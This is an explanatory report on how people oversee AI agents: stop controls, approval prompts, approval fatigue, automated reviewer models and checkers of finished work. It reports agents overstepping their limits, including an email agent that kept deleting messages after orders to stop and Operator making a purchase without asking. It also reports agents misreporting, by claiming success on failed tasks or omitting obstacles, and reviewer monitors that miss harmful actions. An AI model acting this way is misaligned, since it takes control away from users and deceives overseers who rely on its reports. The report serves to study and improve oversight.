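The best model's other scores are more informative. Users intervened at about 37 of the test's 251 steps, and the published scores imply that the model predicted about eight of those interventions and missed the other 29. It also predicted about eight that didn't happen. That is better than asking at random, but a user who checked the agent only when the model predicted an intervention would miss most of the moments when people in the study stepped in.

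Better predictions wouldn't fully solve the problem either, because the models learn from what users did. If people tend to overlook a prechecked insurance box, the model will learn that there is no need to ask about it. Designers who want to catch errors need records of the errors people missed as well as the ones they corrected.

Guo and colleagues also built the predictions into a working agent, which 16 people tried. Its average rating across six questions, on matters such as effort and control, was 36.8% higher than the earlier agent's. Only four of them had also used the earlier agent. That version asked for confirmation much more often, so people may simply have preferred being interrupted less. The ratings don't show whether more errors went unnoticed.

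### An agent that ignored orders to stop

Seconds matter much more when the user wants to stop an agent that is still working than when the agent is waiting for the user, as it was at the checkout.

In February 2026, Summer Yue, who led alignment work at Meta's superintelligence lab, described such a case in posts on X. Yue had asked an OpenClaw agent to suggest which emails in an inbox to delete or archive, but to do nothing without approval. This had worked well on a small test inbox, but on the real one the agent started deleting messages. From a phone, Yue repeatedly ordered it to stop, but it carried on. Yue finally ran to the computer that hosted the agent and shut it down there.

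Yue said the large inbox had filled the agent's working memory, so the software compressed the earlier conversation and lost the instruction to wait for approval. This is one user's explanation, but it fits how such agents work. It also shows why a small trial is a weak test of an agent, because the test inbox was too small to cause the problem.

Yue very quickly noticed the problem, understood it and decided what to do. The takeover failed at the fourth stage because the order to stop went to the model doing the deleting, as one more message to interpret. A reliable stop control has to work outside the model. Pressing it should end the program or withdraw the program's access to the inbox, whatever the model is doing. The control should also work on any device where the user can monitor the agent.

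An agent that deletes two messages a second will delete 240 in the two minutes a user takes to run to another room and stop it. A designer can shorten that delay by putting a stop button on the user's phone, or slow the damage by making the agent wait for approval after, say, 20 deletions. The limit would also protect a user who isn't looking. The instruction to wait for approval should also be a setting in the email software, where the agent can't lose it.

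A stop control also needs regular tests, because otherwise its first test may come during an emergency. A user can start a harmless task, press stop from the phone and check that the agent has stopped, including any copies of itself it has started.

### Putting someone else on call

A passenger in a driverless taxi can sleep because someone else is available to help. When a Waymo car is unsure what to do, for instance because a lorry is blocking the street, it can send a question and its camera views to a remote assistant, who answers the question or suggests a path. The car stays in control and can reject the suggestion, so a slow connection doesn't leave it uncontrolled.

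Waymo needs few people to assist its cars. In February 2026, it said that about 70 assistants were on duty at any time for around 3,000 cars, or one for every 43. This works only if the cars don't all need help at once. In December 2025, a power cut in San Francisco turned off many traffic lights. Waymo's cars can treat a dead light as a four-way stop, but some sent requests for an assistant to confirm this. The assistants received so many requests that they answered late, and cars stood still in traffic.

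The developer of a web agent could provide a similar service. If an assistant earning $20 an hour spends three minutes on each request, and agents ask for help with 5% of tasks, the wages come to 5 cents per task. Training and idle time would add to this, but the total could still be far below the $2 it costs a user to watch a flight booking.

An assistant could tell an agent which button leads to the checkout or whether a payment went through, because the answers are the same for every user. But many of an agent's questions are about what its user wants, and the assistant doesn't know whether a particular traveller would rather pay $26 more or leave at 6 a.m. Developers would need to send those questions to the user. They would also need to hide whatever the assistant doesn't need to see, since the user's screen may show private messages or medical details.

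People other than the user could do some of the supervision. A shop's staff can see whether an order exists, but they have an interest in completing the sale. A bank can hold a suspicious payment, but it usually doesn't know what the user asked the agent to buy. A relative may know the user's preferences well but be no easier to reach than the user. It would probably work best for the developer to handle problems with web pages, the bank to handle suspicious payments, and the user to answer questions about preferences at a convenient time.

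A change to one website could leave many web agents needing help at once. If a large airline redesigned its checkout and 1,000 agents asked for help within a few minutes, 20 assistants taking three minutes per request would need two and a half hours to answer them all. Fares held for 20 minutes would expire long before then. Assistants should therefore be able to send one answer to every agent stuck on the same page, and the agents need a safe default while they wait.

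Remote assistants can take over a user's duty to respond, but like a user on call, they won't hear about mistakes the agent doesn't detect. Before a company tells customers they can stop watching, it also needs a way to find those mistakes, such as software that checks the city and date on every ticket against the customer's request before the agent pays.

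## Approval prompts and standing permissions

An approval prompt can stop mistakes the agent hasn't noticed, which a request for help can't, because the prompt depends on the kind of action rather than on the agent's doubts. An agent that asks before every purchase will ask before it buys a ticket to the wrong Portland, even if it is certain it has the right city.

### Confirmations, watch mode and refusals

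Companies use prompts and similar checkpoints instead of having users watch agents constantly. OpenAI's *Operator System Card* (2025) describes the checkpoints in Operator at its release. The agent asked for confirmation before actions with outside effects, such as completing a purchase or sending an email. On sensitive sites such as email, "watch mode" paused the agent while the user was away. Operator also refused some tasks, including bank transactions and share purchases.

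Before adding these safeguards, OpenAI gave the model 100 prompts like those it expected from users. The model made 13 errors. Users could have reversed eight of them within minutes, but the other five were harder to undo or potentially severe. Those five included an email to the wrong person and a medication reminder with the wrong date.

OpenAI reports that confirmations reduced the risk from Operator's mistakes by about 90%. In a test of 607 tasks, Operator asked for confirmation in 92% of the cases where it should have. The figures are close enough that OpenAI may have counted every prompt as a prevented error, but a prompt prevents an error only if the user notices the mistake. If Operator asks 92% of the time and the user catches, for example, 40% of the errors it asks about, confirmations stop only 37% of all the errors that should have prompted one.

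When OpenAI released ChatGPT agent in July 2025, it compared the new agent with two versions of Operator:

| Test | Operator, GPT-4o version | Operator, o3 version | ChatGPT agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Asked for confirmation when it should have | 90.8% | 92.1% | 91.0% |
| Refused high-stakes financial tasks | 92% | 98% | 89.0% |

According to OpenAI, the confirmation rate was higher for the most consequential actions. It was 100% for financial transactions and changes to sharing permissions, and 99.9% for high-stakes messages. But the new agent was less reliable at refusing tasks. It failed to refuse 11% of the high-stakes financial tasks, compared with 2% for the later version of Operator, though it might still have asked for confirmation before moving any money.

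One missed confirmation is enough to cost a user money. In February 2025, Washington Post columnist Geoffrey Fowler asked OpenAI's Operator to find cheap eggs for delivery. Operator bought a dozen through the delivery service Instacart for $31.43 without asking him to confirm. The purchase also went beyond his request, which was only for a search. OpenAI acknowledged that its safeguards had failed.

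### Current rules

OpenAI's cloud browser still asks for approval before it pays or books, and the company has added a stronger check for dots. *Introducing ChatGPT Wallet* (OpenAI, 2026) describes a payment system that hides the user's card details from the agent and requires a security check for every purchase. The check uses Face ID, according to *OpenAI wants ChatGPT Wallet to be ‘safe and easy to use’* (Constantin, 2026). The wallet was at first limited to US Pro subscribers, but OpenAI extended it to the cheaper Plus plan on 2 December, according to *Dots opens up* (Ortiz, 2026).

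Operator made a payment without asking the user. An agent can't do this if the payment won't go through without a check such as Face ID. Face ID shows that the right person approved the purchase, but not that they read the order.

Anthropic's Claude in Chrome has three modes. In the manual mode, Claude asks before it acts, though one version of the side panel lets the user approve a whole plan at the start. In the automatic mode, software reviews each action and Claude asks only when needed. In the third mode, Claude skips approvals and nothing checks its actions. Anthropic prohibits purchases, account creation and permanent deletions in all three modes. Its rules for the third mode are confusing because it says both that Claude doesn't pause to ask and that Claude always needs explicit permission to enter sensitive information on a website.

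Google's agent may hand the final transaction to the user. This is the strongest kind of confirmation because the user has to make the purchase themselves.

Users can also set some of the rules themselves. Schisgall reports in *Visa to Secure Payments for Shoppers on ChatGPT in OpenAI Partnership* that purchases OpenAI's agents make through Visa are subject to spending limits and required approvals. *Using Ask ChatGPT sidebar and ChatGPT agent on Atlas*, a help page for OpenAI's browser, tells users they can write their own approval checkpoints into the agent's instructions. These instructions are weaker than a limit in the payment system because the model can lose them, as Summer Yue's email agent did.

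### Approval fatigue

Approval prompts protect users only if users read them. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, asks by default before it runs commands or changes files. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reports that users approve 93% of these prompts. Anthropic says this leads to approval fatigue, in which people stop paying close attention to what they approve.

The 93% approval rate doesn't prove this by itself. If 93% of the requests were sensible, a careful user would approve the same share. Better evidence would be the share of harmful requests that people refuse, and how that share changes as they see more prompts.

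In *Let the Agent Do It?*, an October 2026 study of software practitioners, 107 people answered survey questions about permissions. Only 47.7% said they read requests carefully, while 33.6% said they skimmed them and 20.6% said they approved by default. One interviewee complained that reviewing requests defeats the point of working faster, "because every 10 seconds I have to click something". Because the survey figures are self-reported, the true share of careful readers is probably lower.

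About three quarters of practitioners looked more closely at requests to write, delete or gain extra privileges, and 63.6% looked more closely at unexpected requests. Nearly everyone was more willing to let an agent read something than change it, and 81.3% were more willing to grant access when it had clear limits. Practitioners also considered whether they could undo the action. The researchers suggest including that information in the prompt, for example by displaying "non-refundable" beside the price of a flight.

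Many respondents also said they would never let an agent see sensitive data (61.7%) or email and other personal information (58.9%). These respondents mostly use coding agents, which can do a lot without access to either. An agent needs such access to sort an inbox or book a flight, so the same people would have to relax their limits or not use an agent for those tasks.

A refusal can also leave it unclear what the agent may do next. One interviewee refused several requests from Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, which eventually stopped asking and carried on in another way. The interviewee couldn't tell whether it was still respecting the refusals. Similarly, if a user won't let a shopping agent pay with a saved card, the agent could take that to mean either "use another card" or "don't buy the item". The prompt could avoid this ambiguity by offering both as choices.

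### Automated review by a second model

Anthropic responds to approval fatigue by having a second model judge actions in the user's place. Claude Code first allows actions that can't change anything, such as reading files. It also allows edits inside the project folder, which users can review and reverse. The second model reviews all other actions before they happen. It starts with a quick check that tends towards blocking, and reasons at more length only about the actions this check flags. If it blocks an action, the agent receives the reason and looks for a safer way to continue. After three blocks in a row, or 20 in total, the software prompts the user.

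Anthropic published these results:

| Test | Quick check alone | Both checks |
|---|---|---|
| False alarms among 10,000 ordinary actions | 8.5% | 0.4% |
| Misses among 52 real actions that went beyond the user's wishes | 6.6% | 17% |
| Misses among 1,000 artificial attempts to leak data | 1.8% | 5.7% |

The longer check removes about 95% of the false alarms but more than doubles the misses. For ordinary coding this is a reasonable trade, since the quick check's 850 false alarms in 10,000 actions would bring back many of the interruptions the system is meant to remove. For bank transfers, a designer could reasonably keep the quick check's verdict and accept the false alarms.

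The 17% also rests on only 52 cases, so the true rate for actions like these could be anywhere from about 9% to 30%. In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the reviewing model detected the danger but wrongly inferred that the user had consented. Anthropic considers the system a large improvement for people who would otherwise skip all approvals, but not a substitute for careful human review when the stakes are high.

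The reviewer looks for dangerous or unauthorised actions, so its 17% miss rate doesn't measure how often it would miss a wrong flight booking. A ticket to the wrong Portland may look like the purchase the user requested. Finding that error requires a different check that compares the ticket with the user's intentions.

The coding tool Cursor has a similar reviewer. *Governing agent autonomy with Auto-review* (Gomes and McPeak) reports that the reviewer blocks about 4% of the actions it reviews, and that about 7% of chats include at least one interruption. Some business customers had previously seen about 40% of actions blocked. The reviewer therefore interrupts people less, but without a miss rate, these figures don't show how much protection it provides.

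### Standing rules in a simulated day

Standing permissions also reduce prompts. The user decides in advance what an agent may do, and the software applies the rule whenever the agent attempts that kind of action. *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026) compared this design with automated review and with approval of every action. The 113 participants lived in the United States and did not work in the software industry.

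They all supervised an agent through the same simulated day, which included emails, appointments and a trip to the airport. The agent attempted 18 actions. Eleven were necessary for its tasks, and seven were overreach, such as buying a $25 lounge pass, reading private messages, or posting publicly that the user was travelling.

One group approved or refused every action. In the automated-review group, a model had reviewed the actions beforehand, approving eight and sending ten to the participant, including all seven that were overreach. The third group first chose "allow", "ask" or "never" for four kinds of action: spending money, sending or publishing information, deleting things, and accessing private information. Five actions fell outside these categories and ran automatically.

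| Result | Approval of every action | Automated review | Standing rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Participants | 34 | 44 | 35 |
| Overreach blocked | 59.6% | 53.9% | 39.6% |
| Prompts per person | 18.0 | 10.0 | 10.9 |
| Time spent on decisions | 142 seconds | 120 seconds | 129 seconds |
| Overreach approved when a prompt appeared | 40.3% | 46.1% | 66.8% |

After adjustment for the particular actions and their order, standing rules blocked 20.1 percentage points less overreach than requiring approval for every action and 14.5 points less than automated review. The gap with automated review was no longer statistically significant after Yan corrected for multiple comparisons. Nearly all the necessary actions went ahead in every group, so the higher block rates did not come from people refusing everything.

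Standing rules did badly mainly because people used them to postpone decisions. Participants chose "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, "never" for 16 and "allow" for 10. The agent carried out 148 overreach actions in this group. Participants approved 133 of them when prompted, and "allow" rules let through the other 15.

The choice of rule for accessing private information mattered especially. Both of the actions that accessed it were overreach, so a "never" rule would have blocked them without stopping any necessary work. Only 10 of the 35 participants chose that rule. If everyone had, the group's block rate would have risen from 39.6% to about 54%, the same as with automated review. But the participants set their rules before they knew what the agent would try, and "ask" may have seemed the cautious choice.

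It isn't clear why people with standing rules approved so much more overreach when asked. They had made some of their most cautious decisions in advance by setting "never" rules, so those requests never reached a prompt. This could raise the approval rate among the remaining requests, but it can't explain the lower block rate, which counts every overreach action. People who have set rules may also assume that the rules filter out the worst requests, but the experiment didn't test this.

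Some of the approvals were probably not mistakes. A phone call to the airport to confirm a flight counted as overreach because nobody had requested it, but most people would hardly mind, and at least 84% of those asked in each group approved it. The pattern is the same without the phone call: people approved 32% of overreaching actions when they decided on every action, 40% with automated review and 61% with standing rules. Some of these approvals may not be mistakes either, since someone who approves $12 of travel insurance may want it.

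Participants in all three groups reported about the same sense of control, even though one design let through much more overreach than another. A company therefore could not detect this difference by asking users whether they feel in control.

The results come from a single simulated day in which participants risked no money or private data of their own. More than a third of the actions were overreach, far more than most users would see. If overreach were rarer, people would probably miss a larger share of it. The session took about 11 minutes, too short for much approval fatigue or for standing rules to save much time, since people set the rules only once. The rules were also very broad. Someone might choose "allow" for groceries under $60 but not for spending in general.

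Some participants with standing rules joined after the study had stopped assigning people to groups at random. The results were similar when they were excluded.

In real use, rules would also fail to stop some of the actions they cover. In a separate test, Yan used a language model to sort an agent's tools into categories from their descriptions, and a "never" rule failed to stop 14% of the tools it should have stopped. The experiment itself avoided this problem because Yan had sorted all 18 actions by hand.

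### The dispute over requiring approval

Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, argue that people must be able to oversee agents while the agents are working. Developers can't test every sequence of actions in advance, and checking the result can come too late when an action is irreversible. But they argue that current products make people worse at overseeing agents, because constant prompts tire them and long reliance on automation weakens the skills and attention they need to notice a mistake.

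Gomes and McPeak of Cursor argue that asking for approval too often makes agents less safe, because people stop reading the prompts, and that a model should decide most cases in context. Anthropic makes a similar case for its automatic mode. Both companies sell agents that are more attractive when they interrupt less, so their evidence on interruptions needs to come with evidence of how often the model lets through actions that should have been stopped, which only Anthropic supplies.

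Both sides agree that an agent shouldn't prompt the user for every action. Mitchell and colleagues recommend reserving people's attention for decisions that need human judgement and letting software check the rest. They would let the agent finish a unit of work so that the user can review related changes together. Before a consequential step, the agent should require explicit verification, perhaps by offering several options instead of a single proposal to accept. The two sides still disagree about whether a model may make the consequential decisions too.

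Mitchell and colleagues consider the argument that people may learn to supervise agents well, as they learned to judge search results. They reply that a search engine gives people pages to evaluate, while an agent asks them to authorise a chain of actions as it unfolds. Better explanations might also make supervision work, but people rarely read them closely and may trust an agent more than they should because it offers one.

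Mitchell and colleagues argue that even better-aligned models will need oversight, because no agent will be perfect. They add that training could make matters worse. If developers treat approvals as a sign of good work, and tired users approve whatever is easy to skim, agents may learn to write confident summaries that discourage scrutiny. This risk is plausible, but they present it as a possibility, not as something anyone has measured in a product.

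Their case is strongest for irreversible actions. It is weaker for ordinary errands, since most of their evidence of lost skills comes from demanding work such as programming and writing, and checking the date on a plane ticket takes little skill. The argument is also in tension with itself, because the worse people are at supervising, the less protection a mandatory approval provides. In the earlier flight example, a user who caught fewer than about a fifth of the errors gained nothing by watching.

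Yan's results suggest that approval prompts add some safety. People who decided on every action blocked about 60% of the overreach, slightly more than was blocked with automated review. But they approved the other 40%, even in a short session where bad requests were common. In the automated-review group, the model flagged all seven overreach actions that got through, and a person approved each one, so requiring a human to have the final say would not have stopped any of them.

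### Where a prompt is worth the interruption

The break-even formula can be applied to a single prompt. In Yan's experiment, people who approved every action spent about eight seconds on each, which costs 4.4 cents at $20 an hour. If they stop 60% of the bad ones, a prompt is worthwhile when the agent is wrong more often than this:

| Action | Loss avoided by catching an error | Prompt worthwhile above |
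|---|---|---|
| Setting a search filter | $0.10 | 73% |
| Ordering groceries | $29 | 0.25% |
| Buying a flight | $599 | 0.012% |
| Making a bank transfer | $19,999 | 0.0004% |

A prompt before a flight purchase is therefore worth the user's time even if the agent gets only one booking in 8,000 wrong, while watching the whole booking stops being worthwhile once errors fall to one in 120. The 60% catch rate is probably too high for real use, but even a distracted user who catches only 5% of errors should want the prompt if the agent errs on more than about one booking in 700. By contrast, a prompt before each search filter wastes time and makes the user less likely to read the one before payment.

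The calculation applies only to errors that the user can see on the prompt, which would not show that the agent had missed a cheaper fare. It also leaves out the time lost when a prompt interrupts other work. If that adds a minute, the prompt before the flight booking is still worthwhile at one error in 1,000, but the prompt before a grocery order is worthwhile only if the error rate is about 2% or higher.

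For everything else, a firm rule is better than "ask". An agent booking a flight doesn't need to read private messages or delete anything, so those actions can be set to "never". Orders from the household's saved shopping list, limited to $60 each, can be set to "allow". Yan suggests that software could propose such narrow rules when a user keeps approving the same thing, such as messages to one person. But *Let the Agent Do It?* warns that repeated approval may reflect fatigue or time pressure instead of preference, so the software should show the user what a new rule would permit before adopting it.

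Reversible actions in between, such as archiving an email, may not need the user to answer a prompt. Yan proposes a short countdown during which the user can cancel, followed by a chance to undo the action. With routine actions handled in these ways, someone who books ten flights a year would see about ten payment prompts for those flights, few enough to read each one properly.

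## Checking and undoing finished work

A payment prompt shows the user what the agent is about to buy, but agents do much of their work without asking for confirmation. Checking that work afterwards can replace watching only if the user finds the errors in time to undo them and checking takes less effort than watching.

### Programmers who checked and still missed errors

In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) gave 36 programmers a coding agent and six short Python tasks each. The agent's code was correct in two tasks and visibly failed the supplied tests in two others. In the remaining two, it passed the tests but broke one of the written requirements, which made the error silent. The programmers knew that the tests covered only basic functions. Before handing in the code, they could read it, run it on their own examples or question the agent.

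They fixed 28 of 71 silent errors (39%). In 34 of the 43 cases where they failed (79%), they rated their confidence that the code met every requirement at 4 or 5 out of 5.

In 65 of the 71 cases the programmer did some checking beyond the tests, but in 23 cases this was generic, such as rerunning the supplied example or asking the agent to "check" its work. In one task, the agent's code for adding up members' charges ignored refunds instead of subtracting them. Rerunning the example would not necessarily expose this mistake, but trying a charge followed by an equal refund would, because the balance should be zero. Programmers produced evidence that could expose the agent's error in 35 cases, but in five of those they looked at the evidence without realising that anything was wrong.

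Programmers fixed the refund error 75% of the time, but only one in 12 fixed an error that merged back-to-back classes in a timetable. Their average confidence was high in both tasks. Advanced programmers fixed 57% of silent errors, and beginners fixed 17%. Experience with AI agents made no measurable difference.

A visible failure may make people check more carefully, but only briefly. Programmers fixed 12 of 24 silent errors that came right after a visible failure, but only 1 of 11 when a correct task came between the two. The second figure comes from six people, and Dissanayake and colleagues call the result suggestive. Overall, programmers did about as well before they had seen a visible failure (39%) as afterwards (40%).

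Time was the best predictor of success. Programmers spent an average of 10.8 minutes on tasks where they fixed the silent error and 5.8 minutes on tasks where they didn't. Part of that gap must be the time it took to repair the code, so it doesn't prove that slower checking finds more errors. Neither eye movements nor heart and breathing measurements from a smartwatch reliably separated successes from failures.

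The 39% is not evidence for the 40% catch rate in the flight examples, although the two numbers are close. A third of the tasks contained a silent error, far more than a good web agent would produce, and people miss more errors when errors are rare. Checking a ticket is also much easier than checking code, because the traveller knows where they want to go and the confirmation email shows the city and date.

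The difference between generic and specific checks probably does carry over. A traveller who opens the email only to see whether a booking exists is making a generic check, which a ticket to the wrong Portland would pass. A specific check, comparing the city, date, passenger name and price with the original request, would reveal the mistake.

### Checking a web agent's answers

Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues ran three studies of people checking web tasks, with 12 participants in each. In the first, participants ran the pizza, tuna and aquarium tasks described earlier at the same time. The results were wrong in one of nine pizza attempts, five of ten tuna attempts and ten of 12 aquarium attempts. In six of the aquarium attempts, the agent couldn't find the youth price, so it estimated one. Three participants noticed the estimate, but none of them got the right answer.

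The second study tried out three ways of summarising finished work:

| Design | What it shows | Wrong answers recognised | Average time on wrong answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flowchart | The agent's main actions in order | 39% | 7.1 minutes |
| Citation | A written summary linked to screenshots | 52% | 4.9 minutes |
| Specification | The task's requirements and the agent's assumptions | 65% | 9.0 minutes |

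Participants used each design on different tasks, which may explain some of the differences. But those who accepted a wrong answer often said that the agent's process looked reasonable, and a flowchart encourages users to judge the answer by the process. If an agent searches the right route on the right airline's site but misreads the date, its flowchart still looks sensible.

For the third study, the researchers built a display that combined the specification with the agent's full record and linked each requirement to its evidence. They compared it with the ordinary display on eight answers, half of them wrong. The share of correct verdicts rose from 73% to 77%, too small a change to mean much with 12 people. The published averages imply that participants recognised 13 of 24 wrong answers with either display. The whole improvement came from two correct answers that people had wrongly rejected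 with the ordinary display.

The new display cut participants' average time from 271 to 230 seconds when they recognised an error, but raised their average confidence from 3.6 to 4.8 out of 7 when they missed one. The green ticks beside the requirements may explain this higher confidence. The researchers placed the ticks by hand according to the agent's record, so if the agent wrongly recorded a requirement as met, the display showed a tick. A safer display would show a tick only when the evidence came from outside that record, such as from the shop's order page.

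A verdict took nearly four minutes on average, or about $1.25 of a person's time at $20 an hour. That may be cheaper than watching a slow agent do the research, but it is a lot to pay for recognising about half of the wrong answers.

### Software that judges finished work

An AI model can check every task without getting tired. *AGENTREWARDBENCH* (Lù, Kazemnejad and colleagues, 2025) tested 12 AI judges on 1,302 web-agent runs that experts had labelled as successes or failures. For every judge, at least 30% of the runs it accepted had failed. Judges were even worse at detecting unwanted side effects. When a judge based on a small model, GPT-4o mini, flagged a run for side effects, it was right only about 7% of the time.

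A judge's precision is a poor guide for someone deciding whether to stop checking, because it depends on how often the agent fails. The agents in this test failed most of their tasks. If an agent gets 99% of bookings right, a judge that accepts everything has a precision of 99% but catches none of the failures. The user needs to know what share of failures the judge accepts and what share of successes it rejects.

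Rosset, Sharma and colleagues (2026), in *The Art of Building Verifiers for Computer Use Agents*, report both figures for a checker called the Universal Verifier. It writes a list of criteria from the user's request before it sees what the agent did, then finds the most relevant screenshots for each criterion. A separate pass looks for side effects, such as an extra warranty in the cart. The researchers compared it with two older judges on 106 runs that outside annotators had labelled:

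| Checker | Model | Failures accepted | Successes rejected |
|---|---|---|---|
| WebVoyager's judge | GPT-4o | 60% | 12% |
| WebVoyager's judge | GPT-5.2 | 28% | 18% |
| WebJudge | o4-mini | 40% | 12% |
| WebJudge | GPT-5.2 | 26% | 29% |
| Universal Verifier | GPT-5.2 | 8% | 31% |

The older judges did better with a newer model but still accepted more than a quarter of the failures. On another 140 runs, the Universal Verifier accepted 1% of failures, but its designers had used those runs to develop it, so 8% is the fairer estimate.

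Suppose an agent makes 10,000 flight bookings and gets 100 wrong. At these rates, the Universal Verifier would flag 92 of the wrong bookings, along with about 3,070 correct ones. People would have to check about a third of all bookings, and fewer than 3% of those would contain an error. People miss many errors when errors are this rare. A checker built for flights could probably do better, since a ticket's details are easy to compare with a request.

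The Universal Verifier also found failures that people had missed. After reading its reasoning, the outside annotators changed about 17% of their verdicts, nearly always from success to failure, though some may have deferred to it. It was also much stricter than WebVoyager's own judge, giving a GPT-5 agent a success rate of 71.0% compared with the judge's 90.6%. Scores near 99% on WebVoyager may therefore be partly due to lenient grading.

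Checkers do better when they can look beyond screenshots. In *OpenComputer* (2026), a program that read the exact state of the application agreed with human verdicts on 113 of 120 tasks, compared with 95 for a model judge. *VeriCUA* (Sun, Yu and colleagues, 2026) describes a checker that chooses what to inspect, including files, databases and the current screen, and treats the agent's report as a claim to test. The checker marks a requirement as met only if it finds direct evidence, and as unmet only if separate checks contradict it. Otherwise it can decline to decide.

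On simulated phone tasks, the checker reached a decision in 82% of cases and was right in 95% of those. On desktop tasks, it reached a decision in 78% of cases and was right in 89% of those. It also rejected about 80% of the agents' false reports of success. A user could accept the tasks it passes and review only the rest, but the user would still accept about one false report in five.

These results depend on access that a checker wouldn't have on the open web. In the phone tests, the checker could read everything stored on the device, but no airline will let a customer's software search its booking database. When the checker had only recordings of web tasks, it agreed with the reference verdicts 83% of the time. For a purchase, the best available substitutes for direct database access are the shop's order page, the confirmation email and the card statement.

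### Testing the page before and after each action

A checker can also test each step as the agent takes it. *Agents on a LEASH* (Michelson, Bibal and Minton, 2026) describes a system that divides a task into tiny actions and checks the page before and after each one. Before typing a username, the agent confirms that the page has a username box. Afterwards, it reads the box and compares the contents with the intended username. If either test fails, the agent stops.

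The researchers used the system to screen papers submitted to the *Journal of AI Research*, for example by checking that the authors had uploaded a PDF and listed all their names. It made 91 decisions in about two weeks on the live site, of which 82 were correct. It recorded each verdict in a spreadsheet for a person to confirm, so it never rejected a paper by itself. When it failed to find a button or reached the wrong page, it stopped and waited for its next run.

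The page tests didn't prevent the nine wrong decisions, many of which were errors of judgement. For instance, the agent was supposed to check whether authors had answered three questions, but it sometimes marked an answer as missing because it considered the answer inadequate. Similarly, a page test can confirm that a date box contains 11 December, but not that the user meant that Friday rather than the next.

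Michelson and colleagues also ran Comet, Perplexity's AI browser, three times on a private copy of the site with five sample papers. Comet judged every paper correctly in one run and scored 60% in another. In the remaining run, it never finished and made up web addresses six times while logged in with an editor's privileges. LEASH made no mistakes in three runs. The comparison is very small, and it was uneven because the researchers had built LEASH for this job but gave Comet only one general instruction. With LEASH, someone also has to define the steps and tests for every workflow, which makes sense for a household's five regular shops but not for a one-off errand.

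### Shared blind spots and incomplete reports

A checker that relies on the agent's account can repeat the agent's mistakes. In one run that Lù and colleagues examined, the user asked an agent to buy the cheapest cereal with a cartoon character on the box. The agent put the cereal in the cart, said so and stopped without buying it. The judge checking the run wrote that the agent had "successfully identified and purchased" the cereal. In another run, an agent failed several times to apply a search filter and then claimed success, and the judge accepted the claim.

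*From Confident Closing to Silent Failure* (2026) found that agents claimed success in 45–48% of their failures in some customer-service tests, but in only 3% of failures in a telecom test. Models judging the agents' work appeared to respond to confident closing language instead of checking what had changed.

Switching to a different model doesn't solve this if both models read the same misleading record. The results from Sun and colleagues suggest that independent evidence matters a great deal. Their checker ran on the same Google model as the agents and a simpler judge, but it gathered its own evidence and rejected more of the false reports than the judge, which looked only at the evidence it was given. Extra evidence can't correct a misunderstanding that the agent and checker share, though. If both misread "next Friday", the checker will approve a booking for the wrong day, and someone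 has to ask the user which day they meant to catch the error.

A report can also mislead by leaving something out. When OpenAI introduced GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol in November 2026, it said that in two tests they failed to mention obstacles that had blocked their work, such as a missing file, more often than GPT-6 Astra did. Extra instructions in Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, substantially reduced these omissions.

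For a traveller, the equivalent would be an agent that recommends a $284 flight without mentioning that one airline's site wouldn't load. The ticket fully matches the request, so checking it wouldn't show that an airline was missing, even if that airline had a seat for $190. Participants in the Microsoft studies asked for this kind of information, and one preferred the specification design because it showed what the agent had been unable to find. The software around the model could record every page that failed to load and automatically add the list to the report, so the user doesn't depend on the model to mention it.

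### What users can undo

Finding an error helps only if the user can still do something about it. Shi and DiFranzo (2026), in *When Agents Act Unwatched*, recommend that developers state in advance whether someone can reverse, pause or compensate for each kind of action. They don't count retrying an action as recovery, because a second email, for example, doesn't retract the first.

| Action | Possible remedy | What the remedy may not restore |
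|---|---|---|
| Archiving an email | Move it back | Nothing, if the user knows which emails moved |
| Ordering groceries | Cancel before packing, or ask for a refund | The delivery slot |
| Buying a flight | Cancel within any free period, or pay a fee | The original fare, and a hotel booked for the same dates |
| Sending money | Ask the bank or the recipient to return it | The money, if the recipient refuses |
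| Sending an email | Stop it during a short delay | Privacy, once someone has read it |
| Disclosing a passport number | Replace the passport | Control over copies of the old details |

Designers can add some of these remedies themselves. An agent can save emails as drafts for the user to read and send together. The email program can also hold each message for ten minutes before sending it. Both methods make sending reversible for a while, although a user who sends 20 drafts with one click without reading them gains little. For actions such as archiving, the software should record the earlier state so that the user can restore all 200 emails at once without relying on the agent's memory.

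A spending cap limits how much the user may need to recover, though it doesn't undo anything. A refund's value depends on who is liable and how much work the claim takes. A $30 refund that takes an hour of phone calls is worth $10 to someone whose time is worth $20 an hour.

When a user can cancel a booking, checking it afterwards can be a good substitute for watching the agent make it. Suppose an airline allows free cancellation for 24 hours, and the user spends one minute, worth 33 cents, comparing the confirmation with the request. With the earlier catch rate of 40% and a loss of $600, the check is worthwhile if the agent gets more than about one booking in 720 (0.14%) wrong. Watching the whole booking is worthwhile only above 0.83%, so between those two error rates the user should check the booking afterwards instead of watching. If the ticket is non-refundable and discovering the error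 early saves only $100, the check is also worthwhile only above 0.83%.

The check has to happen before the cancellation period ends. A user who first reads the ticket at the airport gets no benefit from a 24-hour window, so the agent or the airline should send the ticket details and the cancellation deadline immediately. An automated checker could compare the details with the user's request within minutes and alert the user only if something differs.

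Users may struggle to find out which remedies an agent offers. Shi and DiFranzo examined 63 public sources on AI agents, made up of 46 research papers and 17 other documents such as technical guides and governance frameworks. They looked for clear descriptions of several functions:

| Function | Sources that describe it clearly |
|---|---|
| Tools the agent can use | 40 |
| Records of what it did | 37 |
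| A checkpoint before consequential actions | 6 |
| Independent validation of the result | 4 |
| Recovery from a wrong action | 2 |
| A way for affected people to challenge an action | 1 |

Another 38 sources described recovery partially. These counts don't show how many products have an undo function, because a company may describe a good refund process elsewhere, and a research paper on planning has little reason to discuss refunds. The sample also isn't representative, since the researchers deliberately chose sources with a lot of technical detail, and one person did the main coding without a second person to test its consistency. Still, the audit shows that even fairly detailed documents tend to explain what an agent can do much better than how to repair what it did.

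Shi and DiFranzo argue that the harder an action is to repair, the more evidence and independent review it needs beforehand. If an agent emails a stranger the medical details of a user's friend, the user can't undo the disclosure, however quickly they discover it. Emails like that have to be checked before they are sent.

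## Whether people's trust matches the agent's reliability

Few users will compare every ticket and email with what they asked for. Users decide what to check partly by how much they trust the agent, so misplaced trust may lead them to carefully review work that is nearly always right and leave the riskiest work unchecked.

### Trust and reliance

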